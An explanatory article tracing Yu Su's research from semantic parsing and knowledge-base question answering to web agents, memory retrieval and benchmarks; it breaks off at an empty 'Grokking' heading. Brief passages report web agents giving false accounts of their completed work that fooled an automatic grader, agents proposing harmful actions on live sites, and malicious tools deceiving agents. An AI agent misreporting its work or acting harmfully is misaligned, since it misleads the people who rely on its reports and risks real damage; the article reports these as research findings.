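# The career and research of Yu Su

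## Doctoral research at UC Santa Barbara, 2012 to 2018

Yu Su is a computer scientist who builds AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people on computers and the web. According to AI Engineer's 2026 speaker profile, *Yu Su*, he is co-founder and chief executive of the agent company NeoCognition and an associate professor at Ohio State University, where he co-directs the natural language processing group.

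Su's research began with the narrower question of how someone who cannot program could query a database. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012 and moved that year to the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), for a PhD under Xifeng Yan, whose group worked on searching large networks of facts. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Towards Democratizing Data Science with Natural Language Interfaces* (2018), Su thanks Yan for not giving up on him early on, when nothing seemed to work.

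Su interned at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in the summer of 2015, was a visiting researcher at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory that autumn, and spent the summers of 2016 and 2017 at Microsoft Research in Redmond. His co-authors in these years include Mudhakar Srivatsa of IBM, Brian Sadler of the Army laboratory, and Ahmed Hassan Awadallah and Ryen White of Microsoft. He also wrote often with Izzeddin Gur and Semih Yavuz, who also worked with Yan, and with Huan Sun, who had moved to Ohio State by 2016.

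### From an English question to an answer

A knowledge base is a database that stores facts as relations between entities, such as a person and a place. Freebase, the large public knowledge base that Su used most, held 41 million entities and 596 million facts in its June 2013 version.

*On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2016) uses small diagrams called graph queries to express questions in a formal form that a database can use. In the graph query for a question about the *Game of Thrones* novels, "How many children of Eddard Stark were born in Winterfell?", one node stands for the unknown person. A parentage link connects it to Eddard Stark, a place-of-birth link connects it to Winterfell, and a "count" function is attached to the unknown node. Software converts the diagram into a query in SPARQL, a language for this kind of database.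 The query finds every entity that satisfies both links and counts them, returning 3.

The first step, turning the sentence into the diagram, is the hard one. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal query or program that a computer can run. A natural language interface is the whole system around semantic parsing that lets people query data or call software in ordinary language.

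Such interfaces are decades old. The early ones used handwritten rules, which were precise but failed when a user chose unexpected words. Statistical models, and later neural networks, handled varied wording much better, but they learn from large numbers of sentences paired with the correct formal query. Su objected that most researchers competed on accuracy and assumed those pairs would be available. Someone who wants to let doctors search a hospital's electronic records in plain English has no such pairs, and can't easily hire people to write them, because the annotators would have to know the query language. Su's dissertation is about building an interface for a new domain that has no training data. The plan was to get a first batch of data cheaply from crowd workers, draw on other domains, and then let users correct the system once it was running.

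### GraphQuestions: writing the query first

Dataset builders had usually gathered questions from people and worked out the answers afterwards. WebQuestions, a widely used dataset, took its questions from Google searches and its answers from crowd workers, and a later check found that only 66% of those answers were completely correct. People also learn which questions a search engine can't handle and stop asking them. Su and colleagues reversed this order. Their program writes a query at random and runs it on Freebase to get the answer, and people only put the query into English.

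The program starts from a class of things, say deceased people, and grows the query by attaching relations such as cause of death or parents. It fills some of the blanks with real entities and may add one of nine functions for counting, comparing or finding extremes. One query built this way asks for people who died of lung cancer before 1960 and had a parent who also died of it. Without the labels that give each variable's type, it reads:

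λx.∃y.∃z. parents(x, y) ∧ causeOfDeath(x, LungCancer) ∧ causeOfDeath(y, LungCancer) ∧ dateOfDeath(x, z) ∧ z < 1960

In words: find every x for which there is a parent y and a date z that make all the conditions true.

Random queries are often silly, so the program filters them twice. It first strips out anything redundant, meaning any part whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. (If a query already asks for the US president whose child is Natasha Obama, her date of birth adds nothing.) The team proved that a query with no redundant part is also minimal, with no smaller query inside it that gives the same answer, so the program can safely test the links one at a time. The second filter estimates how likely anyone is to ask the question at all:

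p(q) = ∏ p(i) × ∏ p(c) × ∏ p(r)

Here i, c and r range over the individuals, classes and relations in the query q, and the probabilities come mainly from how often web pages mention the entities involved. A query for the great-great-grandparents of the industrialist Ernest Solvay scores very low because the parent relation appears in the product four times. The formula treats the parts as independent, which is crude but good enough for filtering out odd queries.

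Graduate students screened the remaining queries and wrote a plain, sometimes clumsy question for each. Then 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk reworded the questions, and the team swapped in other common names for the entities, such as "NYC" for New York City. This produced 5,166 questions from 500 queries. For example, one version of the question about the organisation behind the September 11 attacks is "Who did nine eleven?"

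The team tested three existing systems. SEMPRE and PARASEMPRE are semantic parsers, while JACANA classifies each candidate as an answer or not without producing a formal query. The team scored the systems by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned.

| System | Average F1 (%) | Seconds per question | Score on the fourth-best wording, as a share of the best |
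|---|---|---|---|
| SEMPRE | 10.80 | 56.19 | 37.65% |
| PARASEMPRE | 12.79 | 18.43 | 53.2% |
| JACANA | 5.08 | 2.01 | 36.2% |

On WebQuestions, all three systems had scored between 30% and 40%, with JACANA level with the other two. Their scores differed more on the new dataset, and the results suggested why. JACANA did worst on questions that had several answers or needed arithmetic over them. SEMPRE dropped conditions. When asked about the Stark children, for example, it ignored "born in Winterfell" and counted Jon Snow. The results in the last column are probably the most damaging, because those questions differ only in wording and a user can't know which wording a system handles best.

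Some of the low scores follow from the design, since neither parser could produce the superlatives or comparisons that some questions required. Su and colleagues conceded that questions generated from a database may not match what people want to know. The process was not fully automatic, because students had to screen the queries and write the first English version. The queries had at most three links and one function, and the systems were already failing at that level.

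### Borrowing from other domains

Even cheap data costs something, so the next method reuses existing data. However, a parser trained on basketball statistics learns to produce symbols such as "team" and "season", which are useless in a database of employees. The symbols can also be arbitrary. For example, a database owner may call the employer relation "predicate1".

Su and Yan (2017), in *Cross-domain Semantic Parsing via Paraphrasing*, avoided this problem by keeping the symbols out of the model's input. Fixed rules turn every formal query in a domain into one stilted English sentence, and the model only has to match the user's sentence to the right one. From basketball examples, it learns to match "In which seasons did Kobe Bryant play for the Lakers?" with "Season of player Kobe Bryant whose team is Los Angeles Lakers". If the model also represents "play" as similar to "work" and "team"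 as similar to "employer", it has a good chance of matching a question about employees, "When did Alice start working for McKinsey?", with "Start date of employee Alice whose employer is McKinsey".

The model is a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one string of words and scores another word by word. Given a user's sentence u, it picks the stilted sentence c with the highest probability p(c|u) = ∏ p(cⱼ | u, c₁…cⱼ₋₁). Su and Yan train it on the old domains, then start from those parameters and continue training on whatever examples the new domain has.

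The knowledge that "play" resembles "work" comes from word2vec, a published set of word vectors learned from news text. The vectors posed two problems. The numbers within each vector vary far less than the starting values neural networks normally get, and the vectors range in length from 0.015 to 21.1. The researchers fixed both problems by dividing each vector by its own standard deviation, which leaves the similarities between words intact.

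Su and Yan tested the model on Overnight, a dataset of eight small domains. With random starting vectors and no transfer, it averaged 75.7% accuracy. Raw word2vec vectors lowered the average to 69.5%, but rescaled ones raised it to 78.2%, 2.5 points above random vectors. Training on the other seven domains first added another 2.4 points, bringing accuracy to 80.6%, compared with 79.6% for the best earlier system. That gain slightly understates the benefit of transfer, because Overnight has plenty of data in every domain. When Su and Yan removed part of the target domain's data to imitate a new domain, the advantage of transfer grew.

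People still have to write the rules that turn queries into stilted English, which Su and Yan acknowledged could take a lot of work in a large domain. The model also scored every possible stilted sentence before choosing one. This is feasible for domains with 124 to 624 such sentences but not for Freebase, where the model would have to generate the sentence instead. All eight domains used the same formal language, so transfer between formal languages remained untested. The method reduces the data needed from a new domain but still requires some, because the last training step uses examples from that domain.

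### Letting users correct the machine

The third method came out of the work with Microsoft and moved from databases to web APIs, the commands through which one program uses another over the internet. Microsoft explained in a 2018 blog post that a virtual assistant would no longer need custom code for every service if each service could build a language interface to its own API. Su, Awadallah and four co-authors had already used crowdsourcing to collect natural-language commands for Microsoft's email and calendar search in *Building Natural Language Interfaces to Web APIs* (2017). A model trained on these commands got about half of its test commands wrong.

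In *Natural Language Interfaces with Fine-Grained User Interaction*, Su, Awadallah and colleagues (2018) wanted to let users repair such mistakes by correcting one piece of the command at a time. Showing users the result and asking whether it is right doesn't help much. If a system answers "23" when asked how many provinces China has, the user can't tell whether it answered that question or a different one. If the user says the answer is wrong, thousands of other interpretations are still possible.

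An ordinary sequence-to-sequence network generates the whole command at once, so Su and his colleagues split the task into parts. For "unread emails about PhD study", a controller network first selects the pieces the command needs, in this case a filter on read status and a keyword search. A separate small network, called a module, then generates each piece. Each API has 19 modules, and simple rules turn their output into phrases such as "is not read" or "contains keyword PhD study". The user sees these phrases and can delete one, add one from a list of suggestions, choose another value from a menu, or type a value in.

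Splitting the network did not reduce accuracy. The split version got 59.9% of email commands and 45.3% of calendar commands exactly right, compared with 58.6% and 45.3% for the undivided version. In 87.3% of the failed email commands, the controller had left out a piece. One correction by a simulated user raised accuracy to 91.7% for email and 92.1% for calendar. The simulated user knew the right command in advance and never chose wrongly, so these figures are an upper limit.

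The trial with people is better evidence, though it had only 20 participants, mostly students. Each did ten tasks, half with the correctable interface and half with one where they could only rephrase and try again. They read the tasks in Chinese and typed commands in English so that they couldn't copy the wording. The correctable interface cut average completion time by about 62% and the average number of actions from 5.10 to 3.73, and 17 of the 20 preferred it. However, the software told them whether each attempt had succeeded, which someone searching a real inbox would have to judge for themselves.

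Gur, Yavuz, Su and Yan applied a related idea to databases in *DialSQL* (2018). Their system looks for likely mistakes in a query that another program has written and asks the user multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 69.0%, with an average of 2.4 questions per dialogue.

In the dissertation, each correction was meant to fix the user's current command and also become new training data. The interface would then improve with use and attract more users, who would supply more corrections. Su calls this a closed data loop. In the experiments, however, corrections help only within a single session and are not used to train the model. The chapter leaves learning from use to future work.

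The dissertation's last chapter describes a larger goal, a virtual assistant that could analyse data through conversation. Su's example is an economist who wanted the average brightness of night-time lights along China's roads in 1994 and had to combine nine steps in mapping software to get it. An assistant for such work would have to compose whole programs from a request, whereas a restaurant-booking system fills in fixed blanks such as time and party size. Su left for Microsoft Semantic Machines, a group working on conversational AI, in October 2018. The following June, UC Santa Barbara announced on its *Awards* page that the dissertation had won the Outstanding Dissertation Award in computer science.

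## Microsoft Semantic Machines and the first years at Ohio State, 2018 to early 2023

For most of this period Su worked for Ohio State and Microsoft at the same time. He became a visiting assistant professor at Ohio State in August 2018 and joined Semantic Machines in Berkeley, California, as a researcher that October. In January 2020 he started as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at Ohio State but kept the Microsoft job, later as a senior researcher, until 2024. His Ohio State profile places the Microsoft job before the professorship, while his Microsoft profile lists him as holding both posts.

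Microsoft bought Semantic Machines in May 2018 to improve assistants such as Cortana. These assistants classified each request and then ran a program that a developer had written for that type of request, with blanks for details such as place and date. This approach fails when a request needs several programs at once. Microsoft's researchers gave the example of a user asking how warm it will be during coffee with Megan. The assistant has to identify Megan, find the event in the calendar and pass its time to a weather service, and a developer would have to foresee that exact combination.

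### A conversation as a program

The team published its alternative in September 2020. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Bufe, Burkett and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that translates each thing the user says into a small program and joins the programs from one conversation into a single graph. The paper lists its 45 authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell which parts were Su's.

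Suppose a user asks what time on Tuesday the planning meeting is. Slightly simplified, the model writes:

`start(findEvent(name='planning', start=Tuesday))`

Each function and each value becomes a node in the graph. "Planning" and "Tuesday" feed into `findEvent`, which searches the calendar, and the event it finds feeds into `start`, which returns noon. The user then says, "Sorry, I meant all-hands." That sentence contains no question, and the model translates it as a change to the earlier program:

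`revise(rootLoc=last output, oldLoc=any text, new='all-hands')`

The first argument specifies the computation to repeat, the second specifies the kind of value to replace, and the third gives the new value. The software copies the earlier graph, replaces "planning" with "all-hands" and runs the copy, which returns 2:30 pm. The answer is again a time, and the search still covers only Tuesday, although the user repeated neither detail. The software keeps the original graph in case the user goes back to the planning meeting.

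Another operator, `refer`, handles words such as "that". For "What day of the week is that?" the model generates `dayOfWeek(refer())`, and a fixed rule looks for the most prominent earlier node, starting from the user's last request. The system uses the same mechanisms to handle failed requests. If someone asks for events on February 30, the date function raises an error and the system asks for another date. It then treats the reply "I meant March" as another revision.

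The team collected SMCalFlow, a dataset of 41,517 conversations about calendars, weather, places and people, to train the model. Crowd workers played the user and could ask for whatever they liked, while trained annotators wrote the program for each turn and chose a reply. To test whether the two operators helped, the team trained a second model on programs that spelled out every reference and revision. The model with the operators got 66.5% of test turns exactly right, compared with 60.6% for the other. The gap was larger on turns that referred to something earlier (57.4% against 46.5%) or revised it (56.5% against 47.4%). On MultiWOZ, an older dataset of simpler booking conversations, the operators made no difference to the standard accuracy score.

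The model still got one turn in three wrong. The team examined 100 errors and found that 15 were acceptable readings of what the user had said, so the true error rate is somewhat lower. In another 21, the model had left out part of the request, much as SEMPRE had in the Stark children example.

Errors like these matter more when the system can take a state-changing action, such as cancelling a meeting. Microsoft made the technology the conversational interface of Outlook in 2020. Tellman's *Designing a Framework for Conversational Interfaces* describes what happens when a user of Outlook's mobile app asks to cancel "my meeting with Alice" and several meetings match. The system guesses which one, shows it and asks for confirmation. If the guess is wrong, the user can say "I meant the one-on-one" and the system revises the request without starting again. Su's September 2023 essay *Language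 agents* cites this as a good example of human involvement, because Outlook asked before every state-changing action. Without such a check, an agent that mishears "Sara" as "Satya" might invite the company's chief executive to a meeting. Su adds that frequent confirmation quickly becomes a burden and that there was no good general solution yet.

The approach had some followers outside Microsoft. Joram Meron of Telepathy Labs in Zurich argued in *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) that it deserved more attention, and released a simpler version of the dataset with a basic working system. In *Dataflow Dialogue Generation* (2023), Meron and Guimarães added a simulated user so that the system could produce both sides of a conversation.

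### The Ohio State group

At Ohio State, Su directs the natural language processing group with Huan Sun, a co-author since the Santa Barbara years. The group's early work included database questions, biomedical text and robots that follow instructions in simulated homes. In *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (2020), Su, Sun and three colleagues returned to a problem that Su's dissertation had left open, how to build parsers that learn from use.

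In 2021, Su also took on roles at two research institutes funded by the US National Science Foundation. In July he joined ICICLE, where he and Eric Fosler-Lussier lead the AI team. ICICLE aims to make AI more widely available by improving AI methods and the shared computing systems that run them. In September he became head of the Machine Learning Foundations team at the Imageomics Institute, which develops machine learning that draws on existing biological knowledge.

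In June 2022, a team from the group took third place in Amazon's first Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge, a contest for conversational assistants. That August, Ohio State named Su a Distinguished Assistant Professor of Engineering Inclusive Excellence, citing his contributions to democratizing AI. Its College of Engineering gave him the Lumley Research Award in March 2023.

### GrailQA: three levels of novelty

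Much of the group's work on databases came from Yu Gu, one of Su's doctoral students. In *Beyond I.I.D*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) questioned the usual way of testing question answering, which draws test questions from the same pool as the training data (a condition statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d.). By then Freebase had 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, so no training set could cover everything people might ask. Collecting the questions a working system gets wrong and retraining on them doesn't solve this, because users keep asking new kinds of questions. The same argument suggests that the closed data loop in Su's dissertation is not a complete solution.

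The team defined three levels of novelty by comparing the classes, relations and functions in a question's formal query with those in the training data.

- At the i.i.d. level, training covers every item in the query, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions.
- At the compositional level, training covers every item but not this combination. A model may have seen questions about producers, about shows that a theatre staged and about seating capacity. It must now find theatres with at least 10,000 seats that staged a show produced by Bob Boyett.
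- At the zero-shot level, at least one item is missing from training. "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?" is such a question if training contained nothing about American football.

GrailQA, the dataset built to test all three levels, extends the query-first method of GraphQuestions. This time 6,685 crowd workers did the rewording, producing 64,331 questions from 4,969 basic queries. Half of the test questions are zero-shot, and each of the other two levels makes up a quarter. In a check of 100 queries and their wordings, the overall error rate was 5.6%.

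The team compared answers from a ranking model, which lists possible queries and scores each one, and a writing model, which produces the query piece by piece. They tested each model with GloVe, which gives every word a fixed vector, and with BERT, a pretrained language model that represents a word according to the sentence around it. The results are F1 scores, in per cent.

| Model | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
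|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranking, with GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Writing, with BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Writing, with GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |

BERT made almost no difference on i.i.d. questions, the usual test, but added more than 20 points to both models on zero-shot questions. For the Oakland Raiders question, the writing model with GloVe chose a relation for a team's stadium, which had appeared in training. With BERT, it chose the correct one, for the home team of a football game. The best model scored slightly higher on zero-shot questions than on compositional ones, probably because a new combination needs several parts, while many zero-shot questions involve a single unfamiliar relation.

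Ranking queries also worked better than writing them at every level, mainly because the ranking model had far fewer queries to choose from, only those within two links of an entity named in the question. *Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Gu, Pahuja and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Su co-wrote, explains why narrowing the choice matters so much for knowledge bases. A system that translates questions for an ordinary database is usually given the relevant tables. In a knowledge base, it has to find the relevant part itself, and it tends to return to the parts it saw in training. However, the two-link limit excluded about 20% of the correct queries, and extending it to three links produced too many candidates to score.

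### Pangu: scoring plans instead of writing them

Gu and Su first tried to improve the model that writes the query. Their ArcaneQA system restricts each choice the model makes so that the finished query is certain to run, and the paper on it won an Outstanding Paper Award at the COLING conference in October 2022. Two months later, Gu, Deng and Su (2022) argued in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* that language models shouldn't write the query at all. A model that writes queries needs knowledge of the query language and the contents of the database, and one bad choice can ruin the rest of the query.

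Their framework, Pangu, divides the work. An ordinary program explores the database and proposes plans that are certain to run, and a language model judges how well each plan fits the request. For the question "neil leslie diamond composed what tv song?", the search goes roughly like this:

1. An existing tool recognises Neil Diamond as an entity in the database, and this is the starting plan.
2. The program lists every relation connected to Diamond and makes a short plan from each. The language model scores these plans, and the program keeps the best few, including "things composed by Diamond".
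3. The program runs the plans it kept, looks at what they return, and extends each by one valid piece. "TV songs composed by Diamond" is now one of the candidates.
4. The search stops when the best longer plan scores lower than the best plan so far.

ArcaneQA got the first step of this question right but then chose the wrong function, and ended with recordings of Diamond's compositions.

The score s(u, c) measures how well a candidate plan c matches a request u. In training, Pangu turns the scores at each step into probabilities:

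p(c) = exp(s(u, c)) / Σ exp(s(u, c′))

The sum runs over all the candidates c′ at that step, plus the correct shorter plan from the step before. Training raises the probability of the correct partial plan, so the model should learn to prefer it to wrong plans of the same length and to correct but less complete ones, and to score the finished plan highest. The stopping rule depends on this ordering.

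Pangu can also use a large model without further training. With Codex, OpenAI's model for code, the score was P(c|u) × 0.7ⁿ, where P(c|u) is the probability that Codex would generate the plan and n is the highest number of times any relation appears in it. The 0.7ⁿ factor was necessary because Codex assigned higher probabilities to plans that repeated a relation. The score still relies on Codex's ability to generate text, but Pangu uses it only to compare plans that are already valid.

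With the small BERT model, Pangu reached an F1 of 79.9% on GrailQA, just above the previous best of 78.7%. With T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, it reached 81.7%, scoring 88.8% on i.i.d. questions, 81.5% on compositional ones and 78.5% on zero-shot ones. An earlier system scored 90.6% on the i.i.d. questions, so Pangu's advantage was on questions that differed more from the training data. On a slightly smaller version of GraphQuestions, Pangu raised the record from 34.3% to 52.0% with BERT and 62.2% with T5-3B. With Codex and only ten labelled examples, it reached 42.8%, which suggests the method could help people build interfaces when they have little training data.

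Pangu could still produce plans that ran but were wrong, and its performance fell from 87.0% on questions with one relation to 48.1% on those with three. In a sample of 200 errors, 62% arose because the entity recognition tool had missed an entity, so the search lacked its proper starting point. Pangu was also about twice as slow as ArcaneQA and used about twice the memory, because the model has to score every candidate. Except in the tests with Codex, it needed a full set of questions paired with correct plans.

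The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference in the field, in July 2023. By then, Pangu no longer held the record on GrailQA. A University of Melbourne system is first on the leaderboard on GrailQA's page, *The Strongly Generalizable Question Answering Dataset*, with 84.4% in September 2024. GrailQA may be too easy a test of how well systems handle unfamiliar questions. *Designing Harder Benchmarks for Evaluating Zero Shot Generalizability in Question Answering* introduced GrailQA++, which has a more even mix of query structures, and four leading systems scored significantly lower on it.

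Pangu mattered for Su's later work because very little of it is specific to databases. It addresses grounding, which means linking words or plans to the actual items and actions of a particular environment. A plan can be a database query, a series of clicks on a website, or a robot's movements. Gu and colleagues outlined how the same search could work beyond databases. The program would list the actions currently possible, the language model would pick the best one, and the search would end once the task was done, for example when a robot had made a cup of coffee. Because an ordinary program makes the list, a developer could also leave malicious commands off it, though the team didn't test this.

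Pangu is harder to apply to websites and rooms than to knowledge bases, partly because they call for models that understand images as well as text. Pangu also relies on running unfinished plans to see where they lead. This is harmless in a knowledge base, where it only reads facts, but on a website, trying out a step may send an email or place an order. Gu, Deng and Su turned to websites in 2023 with Mind2Web, a project with Sun and four other colleagues.

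## Research on language agents, memory and implicit reasoning, 2023 to mid-2025

Su explained the move to websites in the September 2023 essay *Language agents*. The idea of a software agent is as old as AI, but that year Auto-GPT, an experimental agent, had collected over 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in four months. Su argued that language made the new agents different. They use it to communicate with people and each other, and also to think, because a large language model can write out intermediate steps and plan from them. Su proposed the name "language agents" for AI agents that do both.

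If someone asks how their weekly average sleep has changed over six months, a language agent could write a database query to get the data, write a Python program to calculate the averages, and then draw a chart in Excel. Previously, a programmer had to connect such tools by hand. In an essay, Su compared older agents, which learned one task such as an Atari game through repetition, to mice learning a maze. Humans can use language to imagine things that haven't happened and to pass on knowledge, and Su thought AI was taking a similar step. The comparison is an analogy more than evidence, and Su warns that many of the essay's opinions are speculative.

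Su divided an agent's tools into read-only tools, such as calculators, and state-changing tools, such as those that send email. Read-only tools carry a moderate risk, because misusing them may put wrong information into the agent's reasoning, while state-changing tools can do immediate harm. Most researchers therefore avoided state-changing tools or used them only in a sandbox. Su thought no existing system chose and used tools reliably enough for real products. He also cited a study by the Ohio State group, which found that language models often accept outside information that contradicts what they have learned if it is coherent and convincing, so a malicious tool could easily deceive an agent.

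Su called the potential risks of language agents "very serious". They inherit problems such as bias and poor privacy from language models, may displace more workers, and can take irreversible actions. Su wanted extreme caution before deploying them, but was "conservatively optimistic" that people could bring them under control. The essay supports this optimism with little more than the expectation that agents will become more reliable, especially with human oversight.

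### Mind2Web: recording tasks on real websites

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), released three months before the essay, is a dataset for building and testing agents that can work on any website. It has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites in 31 domains, whereas earlier datasets used simplified copies of websites or covered only a few sites. Crowd workers proposed the tasks and carried them out in a browser while software recorded every action and saved every page. Each task gives a goal, such as finding tomorrow's weather in New York, and the agent must work out the steps. The average task takes 7.3 actions.

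An average page in the dataset has 1,135 elements, such as buttons, links and text boxes, and its code is so long that giving it all to a language model is expensive. The team's agent, MindAct, therefore uses two models. A small model scores the elements and keeps the best 50. A larger model looks at these five at a time and picks one or none from each group. The chosen elements go into new groups until one is left. As in Pangu, the language model chooses from a list instead of writing its own answer. On new tasks from familiar websites, a version of MindAct got 41.0% of steps right, compared with 17.5% when a model of the same size wrote out the element instead.

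The best version got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% in entirely new domains. Because the last two scores were so close, Deng and colleagues attributed the drop to differences in website design rather than to unfamiliar subjects. Even on familiar websites, this version completed only 5.2% of tasks, because one wrong step made the whole task a failure. If each step independently had a 52% chance of success, a seven-step task would succeed about 1% of the time (0.52⁷ ≈ 0.01).

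However, these scores were too harsh. The saved copies contained only what the crowd worker had opened, so an agent that took another valid route failed. *ScribeAgent* (2024), a paper on a different web agent, reports that the scoring could also mark an agent wrong for choosing an element that did the same thing as the expected one but was nested deeper in the page's code.

### SeeAct: an agent that looks at the page

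MindAct took only a page's code as input. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (January 2024), Zheng, Gou and colleagues instead used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could also understand images. One page's code came to 186,490 tokens, the small units a model processes, while its screenshot needed only 1,445.

Their agent, SeeAct, works in two stages. GPT-4V first uses a screenshot to describe the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button when the task is to rent a truck at the lowest rate. The software then has to find that button in the page's code, which is the same grounding problem as in Pangu. The team compared three automatic methods for doing this with a person who identified the element GPT-4V had described. The table shows the percentage of steps each got right on saved pages, with 30 tasks per column.

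| How SeeAct finds the element | Familiar websites | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V describes its type and text, and software searches for a match | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4V reads a numbered label drawn on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4V picks from a list of elements in the page's code | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| A person finds it | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GPT-4V was much better at choosing an action than at locating the right element on the page, a step called grounding. Numbered labels had worked well on ordinary photographs but worked less well on web pages, which are more crowded. In a sample of 100 grounding errors with this method, GPT-4V made up a label in 54 and matched an element to the wrong label in 46.

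The team also ran 90 tasks on live websites, with a person judging whether each succeeded. SeeAct completed 51.1% with human grounding and 37.8% with the best automatic method, while a text-only agent using GPT-4 completed 13.3%. On saved pages, the automatic version had completed 3.3% of whole tasks. Most of the difference between its two scores came from how the agent was tested, since a live website lets an agent take a different route or recover from a mistake.

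Live testing also meant that mistakes could have real effects. Zheng and colleagues left out tasks that needed a login and watched for actions such as placing an order. They noticed that the agents could propose harmful actions, so a person checked every action before it ran. The 51.1% therefore doesn't measure how well the model would work alone, because it had human help with finding the buttons and checking for harm.

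### Online-Mind2Web: checking the reported progress

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular test on live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025), a collaboration between Ohio State and the University of California, Berkeley, found that the test was too easy. It covered only 15 websites, and a simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results could solve 51% of a sample of its tasks. WebVoyager's automatic grader also passed many failed attempts, often because it relied on an agent's false account of what it had done.

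The replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The team couldn't reuse Mind2Web unchanged because, within two years, 47% of 650 sampled tasks had become impossible or had outdated solutions. They kept or rewrote 191 of the old tasks, took 34 from another dataset and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search program solved 22% of a sample of the 300 tasks.

At least two people graded every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of these was SeeAct, which was by then more than a year old. Operator did well partly because it checked its own work and corrected missing search filters. It used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and took up to 44 minutes on hard ones. More than half of its errors involved filters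 or sorting, such as applying the wrong price range.

The comparison has some limits. Three of the researchers had also built SeeAct. The team started every agent on the right website and told it not to use Google, which tests navigation but isn't quite how people use these products. They also excluded websites with strong bot protection, which would have made the tasks harder. Still, an outside test, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), supports the finding that newer agent software had added little. It ran SeeAct and Browser Use, a newer agent, with 12 language models. SeeAct with GPT-5 had the best result, 42.3%, at a cost of $171. Browser Use's best result was 40.0%, at a cost of $1,577.

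Because human grading is slow, Xue and colleagues also built an automatic grader called WebJudge. It lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses these and the agent's actions to judge whether the task succeeded. It does not use the agent's own final report. WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments about 85% of the time, so it is useful for comparing agents but unreliable on any single attempt. Newer computer-use agents, which operate websites and computer programs for a user, have since surpassed all these agents' scores.

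### HippoRAG: connecting facts from different documents

Su's essay had also criticised how agents remember things. Su compared the text a model is working on to human working memory. For long-term memory, developers usually stored passages as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and retrieved the ones closest to a question. Su objected that these stores lacked the structure and dense connections of human long-term memory.

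Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) tried to add the missing connections in *HippoRAG*. Their example is the question of which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. One passage may say that Thomas Südhof is at Stanford and another that he studies Alzheimer's. A standard system compares each passage with the question separately, so unless one passage mentions both facts, the system has to pick from perhaps thousands of passages about Stanford professors or Alzheimer's researchers.

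HippoRAG works in four steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads each passage and extracts its facts as links between names and concepts. Together they form a graph, much like the knowledge bases in Su's earlier work but without a fixed set of relations. The software also links phrases with similar meanings.
2. When a question arrives, the model picks out its named entities, here "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and the software finds them in the graph.
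3. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank spreads probability outwards from these entities. It works like a walker who starts at one of them, follows random links and regularly jumps back to the start. Südhof gets a high probability because links from both entities lead there. Entities that appear in fewer passages get more weight at the start.
4. The software scores each passage and retrieves the highest-scoring ones.

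The score of passage j is

score(j) = Σ pᵢ × nᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability that reached item i in the graph, and nᵢⱼ is the number of times that item appears in the passage.

The name comes from the hippocampus, the part of the brain that, according to one theory, stores an index linking memories held elsewhere. The graph serves as that index. New information only requires new links, so the language model doesn't need retraining.

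The team tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and compared it with ColBERTv2, a strong standard retriever. The first two columns show the percentage of the needed passages that appeared in the top five, and the last two show the F1 score of the final answers.

| Dataset | Passages, ColBERTv2 | Passages, HippoRAG | Answers, ColBERTv2 | Answers, HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
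| MuSiQue | 49.2 | 51.9 | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 59.5 |
| HotpotQA | 79.3 | 77.7 | 57.7 | 55.0 |

HippoRAG's large gain was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions centre on named entities and so suit the method. It found every needed passage for 75.7% of questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2. The gain on MuSiQue was small, and HippoRAG did slightly worse on HotpotQA, where questions depend less on combining passages. HippoRAG roughly matched a system that searches repeatedly, while its retrieval was 10 to 30 times cheaper and 6 to 13 times faster. These figures exclude building the graph.

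HippoRAG ranked Südhof first for the Stanford question and the other systems missed him, but the evidence for questions of this type is only a handful of examples. Most of HippoRAG's errors came from missed entities or badly extracted facts. The largest collection had fewer than 12,000 passages, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues said that they still had to show the method worked at a much larger scale. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, which makes more use of the passages themselves, and presented it as a step towards continual learning, in which a system's experience after deployment improves its later behaviour.

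### Grokking: reasoning inside the network

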